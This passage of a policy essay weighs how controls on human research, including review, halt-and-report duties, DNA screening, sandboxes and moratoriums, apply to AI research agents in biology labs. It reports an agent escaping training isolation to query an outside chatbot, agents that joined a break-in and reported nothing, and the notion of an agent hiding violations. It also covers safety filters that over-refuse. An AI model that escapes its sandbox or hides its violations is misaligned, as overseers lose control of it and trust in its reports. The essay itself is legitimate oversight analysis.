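These figures make the models look worse than they would in ordinary work. Li and colleagues started from tasks that had already tripped up another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two out of three runs. Five safe attempts in a row is also a strict standard. If every task were equally hard, a model that was safe 94% of the time would meet it on only

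0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73

or 73% of tasks, which is about what GPT-6 Astra achieved.

But the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had been safe on a random 62% of attempts, it would have been safe on all five attempts for about 9% of tasks and unsafe on all five for less than 1%. It was in fact safe on all five for about 9%, but unsafe on all five for 48%. It seems to have had consistent blind spots, so running it again and comparing the answers would not have revealed them. The same would be true of a research agent that consistently misjudged one kind of experiment.

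Office tasks are a limited guide to how agents behave in laboratories, where the rules are more often written down and the harm can be much greater. They show that recent models can cause harm while carrying out a harmless request, but not that an agent would choose a dangerous experiment in order to learn from it. LabSafety Bench, SciSafetyBench and BARC-Bench don't show this either, because they all start with a task that somebody else has set.

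In a direct test, researchers would give an agent a question and let it choose among several simulated experiments, the most informative of which would also be the most harmful. They could then vary how much more the harmful experiment would reveal and see whether the agent's choice changed. They would have to test the complete agent because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a safety check on a model in conversation does not carry over once the model has tools and can run code.

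### Where the evidence is about misuse

Some of the evidence that people cite for dangerous research by AI systems is about human misuse. Ding and colleagues describe the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions to measure what a model knows about hazardous subjects. A high score means the model might help someone who wanted to do harm, but the benchmark doesn't measure what the model would choose to investigate.

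*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In every case, the idea came from a person. Two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic found it difficult to tell what the users intended.

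In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed the aim of a drug-discovery model to see what would happen, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model, which showed no curiosity of its own, proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. The researchers did not make any of them.

### More experiments, more accidents

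An agent can cause an accident without being curious or malicious. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (GovAI, August 2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that governments have concentrated on the misuse of AI in biology and should pay more attention to mistakes. They expect AI to increase the amount and speed of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Some newcomers will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with good intentions but little safety training.

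The number of experiments designed by AI is already growing. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by roughly 40%. The experiments posed very little danger because the mixtures were all variations on one harmless process.

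The argument is stronger for dangerous material. If AI led to 1,000 more laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, and they had the infection rate from the bird flu dispute (four in 2,044 laboratory-years), the expected number of extra infections each year would be

1,000 × 4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 2

Laboratories without trained staff would probably have a worse safety record. More automation might improve it, because robots can't catch diseases and fewer people would be exposed. Whether AI raises the total risk therefore depends on whether the risk of each experiment falls faster than the number of experiments rises. Sudarshan and Hersman say only that the total may rise, which seems right.

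Automation also brings its own errors. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and mixed-up samples among the problems of biological experiments. A robot that picked up the wrong tube could treat dangerous material as harmless, as CDC staff did in 2014, and might repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone checked.

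Sudarshan and Hersman propose safety certificates for users of the riskiest AI tools, a register of accidents and near misses, and safety checks by insurers and funders. For automated laboratories, they want standards for physical containment and agreed conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

### What still slows the machines down

Other researchers think AI scientists remain far less independent than the publicity suggests. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) found no verified case of an agent making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it by experiment without help. AI systems had proposed drug candidates that later worked in laboratory tests, but people had chosen the problems and done the physical experiments.

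King disagrees about the history. He credits Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast, with discovering new knowledge through its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments. The two accounts may differ only in their standards for a discovery. AutoDNA doesn't settle the question, because it improved known methods and discovery wasn't its goal.

Harm is possible under both accounts. An agent can hurt someone with an experiment that discovers nothing, and a machine that is bad at confirming its results may also be bad at recognising a dangerous one, since judging whether a material is safe requires knowing what it is. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported dozens of new compounds. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* explains that the lab's team later had to correct the paper after outside researchers questioned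 whether the materials were new. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, the robots had worked properly, and the errors came from accepting the automated analysis without an independent check.

Physical work is also expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that as ideas become almost effortless to generate, testing them becomes the bottleneck. Some experiments need scarce materials or time on a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, and drug trials need human volunteers. Bringing one new drug to market costs an estimated $2.6 billion. Agents could run simulations instead, but these are often crude, and agents are good at finding solutions that work only in simulation.

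These limits make it unlikely that agents will soon run large, unsupervised programmes across all of science. But skill is a weaker limit than it was, since a user of AutoDNA can request an experiment in one sentence. Money may not limit automated laboratories for long either. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that the company Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars to build them.

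Cost also limits useful research more than harmful research. A new drug has to pass years of trials before it can help many patients, but a dangerous virus could spread without any trials.

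## Which controls on human research could govern AI research agents

Most controls on human research rely on at least one of four facts: a scientist who breaks the rules can lose a grant, a laboratory or a career; the work usually takes months; dangerous materials are hard to get; and somebody has signed the paperwork. An AI agent has no career to lose and can do some work much faster than a person. But it still needs materials, and the people who run it can still be identified and lose their jobs.

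*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes human science as an economy in which researchers trade effort for reputation, while peer review and tenure help allocate scarce resources. The paper argues that these slow, partly informal arrangements may not suit AI agents, which might instead need cryptographically verifiable reputations. A bad record would help people decide which agents to trust, but it would deter only agents that wanted something a good record could bring. A knowledge-seeking agent might be deterred, because losing access to laboratories would stop it learning, but it would also have a reason to hide violations.

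### Prior review

An ethics board or biosafety committee reviews a plan and relies on a named scientist to follow it. Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, the scientist must also tell the funding agency if the project's aims change. Agents like AutoDNA's can revise their plan after every round of results, so an approval may soon be out of date.

Reviewers are also much slower than agents. The federal review body has 90 days to assess a project, whereas GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months. A committee could not read a proposal for each mixture, but it could approve a range of experiments by listing the organisms, materials and procedures an agent may use. Software could then block everything else. In one way this would be more reliable than the review of human research, where a committee has to trust scientists to keep to the plan.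 The hard part would be drawing up a list whose items are safe in combination as well as separately.

The reviews that AI companies had adopted by late 2026 mostly concern models, not experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

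OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding what it does. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it does not yet claim to meet the standard. The collider safety reports were much like safety cases, and their errors suggest that someone outside the project should look for flaws in such documents.

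Two proposals from Anthropic would involve outsiders. In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

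A model that passed all these tests could still choose a dangerous experiment a month later, so someone would also have to review what it proposes to do. OpenAI's closest equivalent is Auto-Review, which checks potentially risky actions by the company's coding assistant and refers them back to the user. A laboratory would need a version that could assess biology experiments.

### The duty to stop and report

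Federally funded American scientists must halt work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research and report it within 24 hours. The rule works only if the scientist recognises the danger and fears the penalty for not reporting more than the consequences of stopping.

AI agents have a poor record of reporting problems, since none is known to have alerted a human during the Hugging Face attack. Developers could train agents to do this, but a separate system that monitors the agent and can stop it would be safer because it would not depend on the agent.

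People can stop an agent much more thoroughly than they can stop a scientist. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. Output also stops if Control Room fails. Such a system is useful to OpenAI because nobody can follow every action in its larger projects. 日本時事新聞 reports that in one project, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

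Deciding to stop an AI agent can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, an agent in a training exercise that involved searching for information got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. If most of that time went on working out what had happened, a switch that could stop the job in 35 seconds would have made little difference. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

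A dangerous biological result is harder to define and detect than an internet connection, because it may look like an ordinary measurement until an expert reads it. Shutting down the agent also doesn't stop the experiment, because a culture keeps growing. GovAI's proposal for automated laboratories sensibly combines stop conditions with standards for physical containment.

Companies still have wide discretion over what they report. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary scheme for disclosing model behavior that developers did not intend. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal advisory group decides when staff disagree. OpenAI published its first six reports on September 16, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the new process the same day.

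European law may require more. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (whose full title ends "If We're Lucky") notes that OpenAI also reported the July break-in to the EU's AI Office, and that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the company's duties under Californian and European law, applies to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so a reporting duty limited to released products would not have covered them.

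### Control of materials, including DNA orders

Limits on materials depend less on who the researcher is than the other controls do, because a supplier that refuses to ship a dangerous item stops a curious AI agent as effectively as it stops a terrorist.

Suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If something matches, a person can investigate before the supplier ships anything. The sequence comparison works just as well when an agent places the order. The customer check is meant to catch suspicious buyers, so it is weaker when an agent orders through a respectable company's account. The supplier might not know that no person at the company had chosen the experiment. Suppliers could restore part of the check by asking for the name of someone who has read and approved the order.

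Screening can also miss a new design that doesn't resemble anything already listed as dangerous. A laboratory that makes its own DNA will place fewer orders to screen, which is a good reason for the US screening policy to cover DNA-making machines as well. The policy's purchasing rules don't take effect until 2027, and they won't bind buyers without federal funding.

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures that RAND, a research organisation, proposed in August. They include disrupting access to the materials for a weapon and restricting the most sensitive biological data. RAND aims the measures at people who want to do harm, but limits on materials would also stop an agent whose user does not intend harm.

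Computing power and network access are the equivalent of scarce materials for research on a computer. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out so staff can find weak points.

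A model loses some of this isolation when staff begin using it for ordinary work, because it can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk. Isolation is hard to maintain because an agent needs much of that access to do useful research.

### Review before publication

Journals have influence over scientists because scientists want credit for their work. Even so, the US board that had asked for cuts to the bird flu papers reversed its position within months. The US government's 2026 policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review for potentially dangerous research.

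An agent can share its findings without publishing them in a journal. Other agents may read them as soon as it writes them in a file or message, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. A company might also keep a result secret for commercial reasons, which would limit the information hazard but hide the result from outsiders who could recognise the danger.

AI developers try to control who gets an answer. OpenAI uses programs called classifiers to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons, among other things, and offers its life sciences model, Rosalind, only to vetted users. According to Owens, Anthropic doesn't make protein design generally available in its most capable model. Such restrictions can work before anyone has read a result, earlier than a journal can act. But they are mainly meant to stop misuse, and may not catch a dangerous finding that an approved user's agent makes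 by accident in a harmless project.

### Conditions on funding

NIH could make rules for recombinant DNA in 1976 because it paid for the vast majority of the research. The leading AI companies are funded by investors and customers, so no public funder has comparable influence over them. Conditions on a federal grant to a university still apply if an AI agent plans the experiment, because the policy behind them defines dangerous research by its possible results.

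GovAI wants funders, investors and insurers to consider biosafety standards before they commit money. Insurers have their own reason to do so, since they pay for accidents. But a pandemic would cause far more damage than any insurer could pay for, so the worst case may hardly affect the price of a policy.

Amodei relies partly on competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may help when job candidates can see the practice, but losing recruits is a much weaker threat than losing a grant. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition pushes companies towards carelessness.

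### Moratoriums

The 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments worked among a small group of scientists who cared about their reputations and expected to resume within months. An agent can't promise such a halt on anyone's behalf, but its developer can stop every copy it runs. OpenAI did this in September, after suspending reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks in August. Neither pause applied to its competitors, and OpenAI decided when each would end.

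On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability.

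The Berg letter of 1974 and "Pacing the Frontier" both came from people in the field. Several of Berg's cosigners led the laboratories doing the work, and they postponed their own experiments. The AI employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow down later, which is a smaller sacrifice, though most of them could not have halted their company's research anyway.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower gains in capability. In the November sequel, he proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models at an increasing pace. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days after a new model, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. The company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

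Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability once self-improvement takes off. The waiting periods would then add

6 × 14 = 84 days

in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is too short to provide them. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

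For hazardous research, a more basic problem with Anthropic's 14-day wait is that it covers only work on improving future AI models. It would not prevent a new model from choosing biology experiments on its first day. A closer equivalent of the 1974 moratorium would be an agreement to bar agents from choosing experiments with certain dangerous organisms until someone has tested how they choose. This would affect far less research than a general pause, and suppliers and laboratories could help enforce it.

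### Independent investigation

Investigators of human research depend on records, witnesses and sometimes the power to demand both. With an agent, they may have much better records, since a computer can store every message and command. They can also do something impossible with a scientist, which is to restart the same model with different evidence and see what it does, as Anthropic's researchers did after the company's own incidents. But an agent's explanation of its motives may be unreliable, and investigators can rerun a model only if the company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, for example, could not rerun OpenAI's research model.

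King calls for AI scientists to keep complete provenance, a record of where every result came from. He also lists moral responsibility among the areas where humans remain superior. An investigation that blames only the agent would therefore leave out the people who gave it a goal and a laboratory, who are also the only ones a court can punish.

By November 2026, outside evaluators had begun working inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Amodei says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. He wants the law to require such evaluators at frontier companies. Until it does, a company can decide whom to invite and could end the arrangement.

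### The controls compared

| Control | What it relies on in human science | How far it works for an agent | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Slow work and a named scientist who follows the plan | Poorly for each experiment, better for a fixed range of them | OpenAI's reviews of models and early work on safety cases |
| Duty to stop and report | A researcher who sees the danger and fears the penalty | Outsiders must detect the danger, but can halt the agent quickly | 35-second halt orders, voluntary disclosure and some legal duties |
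| Control of materials | Scarce materials and cautious suppliers | Well for physical work, if suppliers recognise the danger | DNA order screening, and no live internet in OpenAI's frontier training |
| Review before publication | Authors who want credit from journals | Poorly, because agents can share results at once | Output filters and vetted access |
| Conditions on funding | Dependence on public grants | Only where the people running the agent need the money | Federal grant rules, with proposed checks by insurers and investors |
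| Moratoriums | A small field in which reputation matters | One developer can stop all its copies, but rivals may continue | Company pauses, Anthropic's 14-day wait and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| Independent investigation | Records, witnesses and legal powers | Better records and reruns, but less reliable testimony | Evaluators whom companies invite |

### A company without federal funding

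Suppose an American company that takes no federal money gives an agent an automated biology laboratory and a harmless question to answer. The agent chooses its own experiments. One of them has a substantial risk of making a microbe more dangerous, and the possible consequences are serious enough to meet the U.S. Government definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy would apply as follows:

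1. The agent compares possible experiments on a computer. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, so the agent can continue.
2. The agent chooses the dangerous experiment. A principal investigator would have to attest to the danger before applying for a federal grant, but the company isn't applying for one. The policy defines a principal investigator as the senior or key person seeking or receiving federal research funds, so the company doesn't even have one.
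3. Nobody has to review the choice. The company has no duty to set up a review committee, and the government-wide body examines only projects that a federal agency is considering.
4. The laboratory orders its materials. The federal screening policy doesn't restrict where the company buys them. Its supplier may screen orders anyway, in which case an outsider might ask the first question about the experiment.
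5. The experiment produces a dangerous result. The duty to halt and report within 24 hours falls on the principal investigator, so the agent may begin another round.
6. The company decides whether to tell anyone. If it submits a paper, the journal may or may not review the danger.

The policy only encourages the company to adopt equivalent oversight, and the possible loss of future federal money would do little to deter a company that never wants any. Other laws would still apply. For example, the company would need permission to hold a pathogen covered by the Federal Select Agent Program, and anyone it injured might sue. But the program covers only listed pathogens and toxins, and a lawsuit comes after the injury.

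A company that accepted one federal life sciences grant would have to check its self-funded work for dangerous research, but it could still do that research and would have to report it only once a year. An agent that completed one round of research a week could finish about 50 rounds between reports.

All the duties would apply if the whole project were federally funded, but they depend on a person knowing what the experiment will be. An investigator could honestly attest that the question is harmless before the agent has chosen how to answer it. A new law could extend the duties to projects without federal funding, but experiments that the agent chooses later would need a different rule. For example, the rule could require the investigator to attest to the full range of experiments the agent may choose and to approve any exception personally.

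### Rasmussen's complaint

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (October 2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in her own field. In her version, a novel virus leaks from Lab 1 into a competing laboratory, and later leaks reach the government of Australia. Lab 2 has its own leaks and boasts about how dangerous its viruses are. Labs 3 and 4 then announce that their viruses have escaped too. An imagined member of the public asks for outside oversight and grows more alarmed when none arrives.

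Rasmussen points out that virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and resents being told by a largely self-regulated industry that virologists can't regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar objection to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the head of the company winning the race should decide how to slow it.

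Comparing the agents to an escaped virus is unfair in one respect, because a virus can keep spreading from person to person after the laboratory has closed, whereas Hugging Face could lock the agents out. But the comparison is hard to dispute on oversight. OpenAI set the dates that an outside investigation covered, and a virology laboratory whose organisms had escaped could not expect to do that.

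Virology's own rules have been late and patchy, though. The United States had no general policy for research that risks catastrophe at the time of the bird flu experiments, its 2024 policy never took effect, and its 2026 ban doesn't cover privately funded work. Rasmussen's claim that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks" therefore overstates the controls. If a field with decades of oversight still has these gaps, AI companies are unlikely to avoid them by regulating themselves.

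Amodei has said that Anthropic was wary of legislation in 2023 and 2024 because it didn't yet know exactly how AI's risks would appear or how to test for them. The company could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but a law written then might have produced pointless paperwork. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This argument for waiting was reasonable then, but it is weaker now that agents have broken into real systems and run real laboratories.

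### The cost of stopping useful research

Controls can also do harm by stopping research that would have helped people. The tuberculosis projects suspended in 2025 and some of SafeScientist's many refusals may be examples.

Even an accurate filter would stop a lot of safe research if dangerous experiments are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 proposed experiments is dangerous, and that a screening program catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly stops 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals it would stop about

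0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 101

of which 100 would be safe. Losing 100 experiments to prevent one might be worthwhile if that one could start a pandemic, but not if it could only ruin some equipment. A better arrangement would be to send the 101 to human reviewers, who would have to read only about 1% of the proposals and could release most of them.

Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, makes a similar case for data. She told Owens that open biological data exist "for discovery and saving lives", and proposed tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still use the data most easily misused. Tiers would help an agent's user get the data, but the agent could still choose a dangerous experiment with them, so experiments would need review even when the user has been vetted.

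The delay from human review matters more as research gets faster. A week's wait makes little difference to a five-year project, but it would have doubled the length of AutoDNA's most complicated demonstration in 2025. Companies will be under pressure to let the screening program make the final decision. This would save the week but bring back the 100 mistaken refusals, unless companies also set the program to stop fewer experiments, in which case it would miss more of the dangerous ones.
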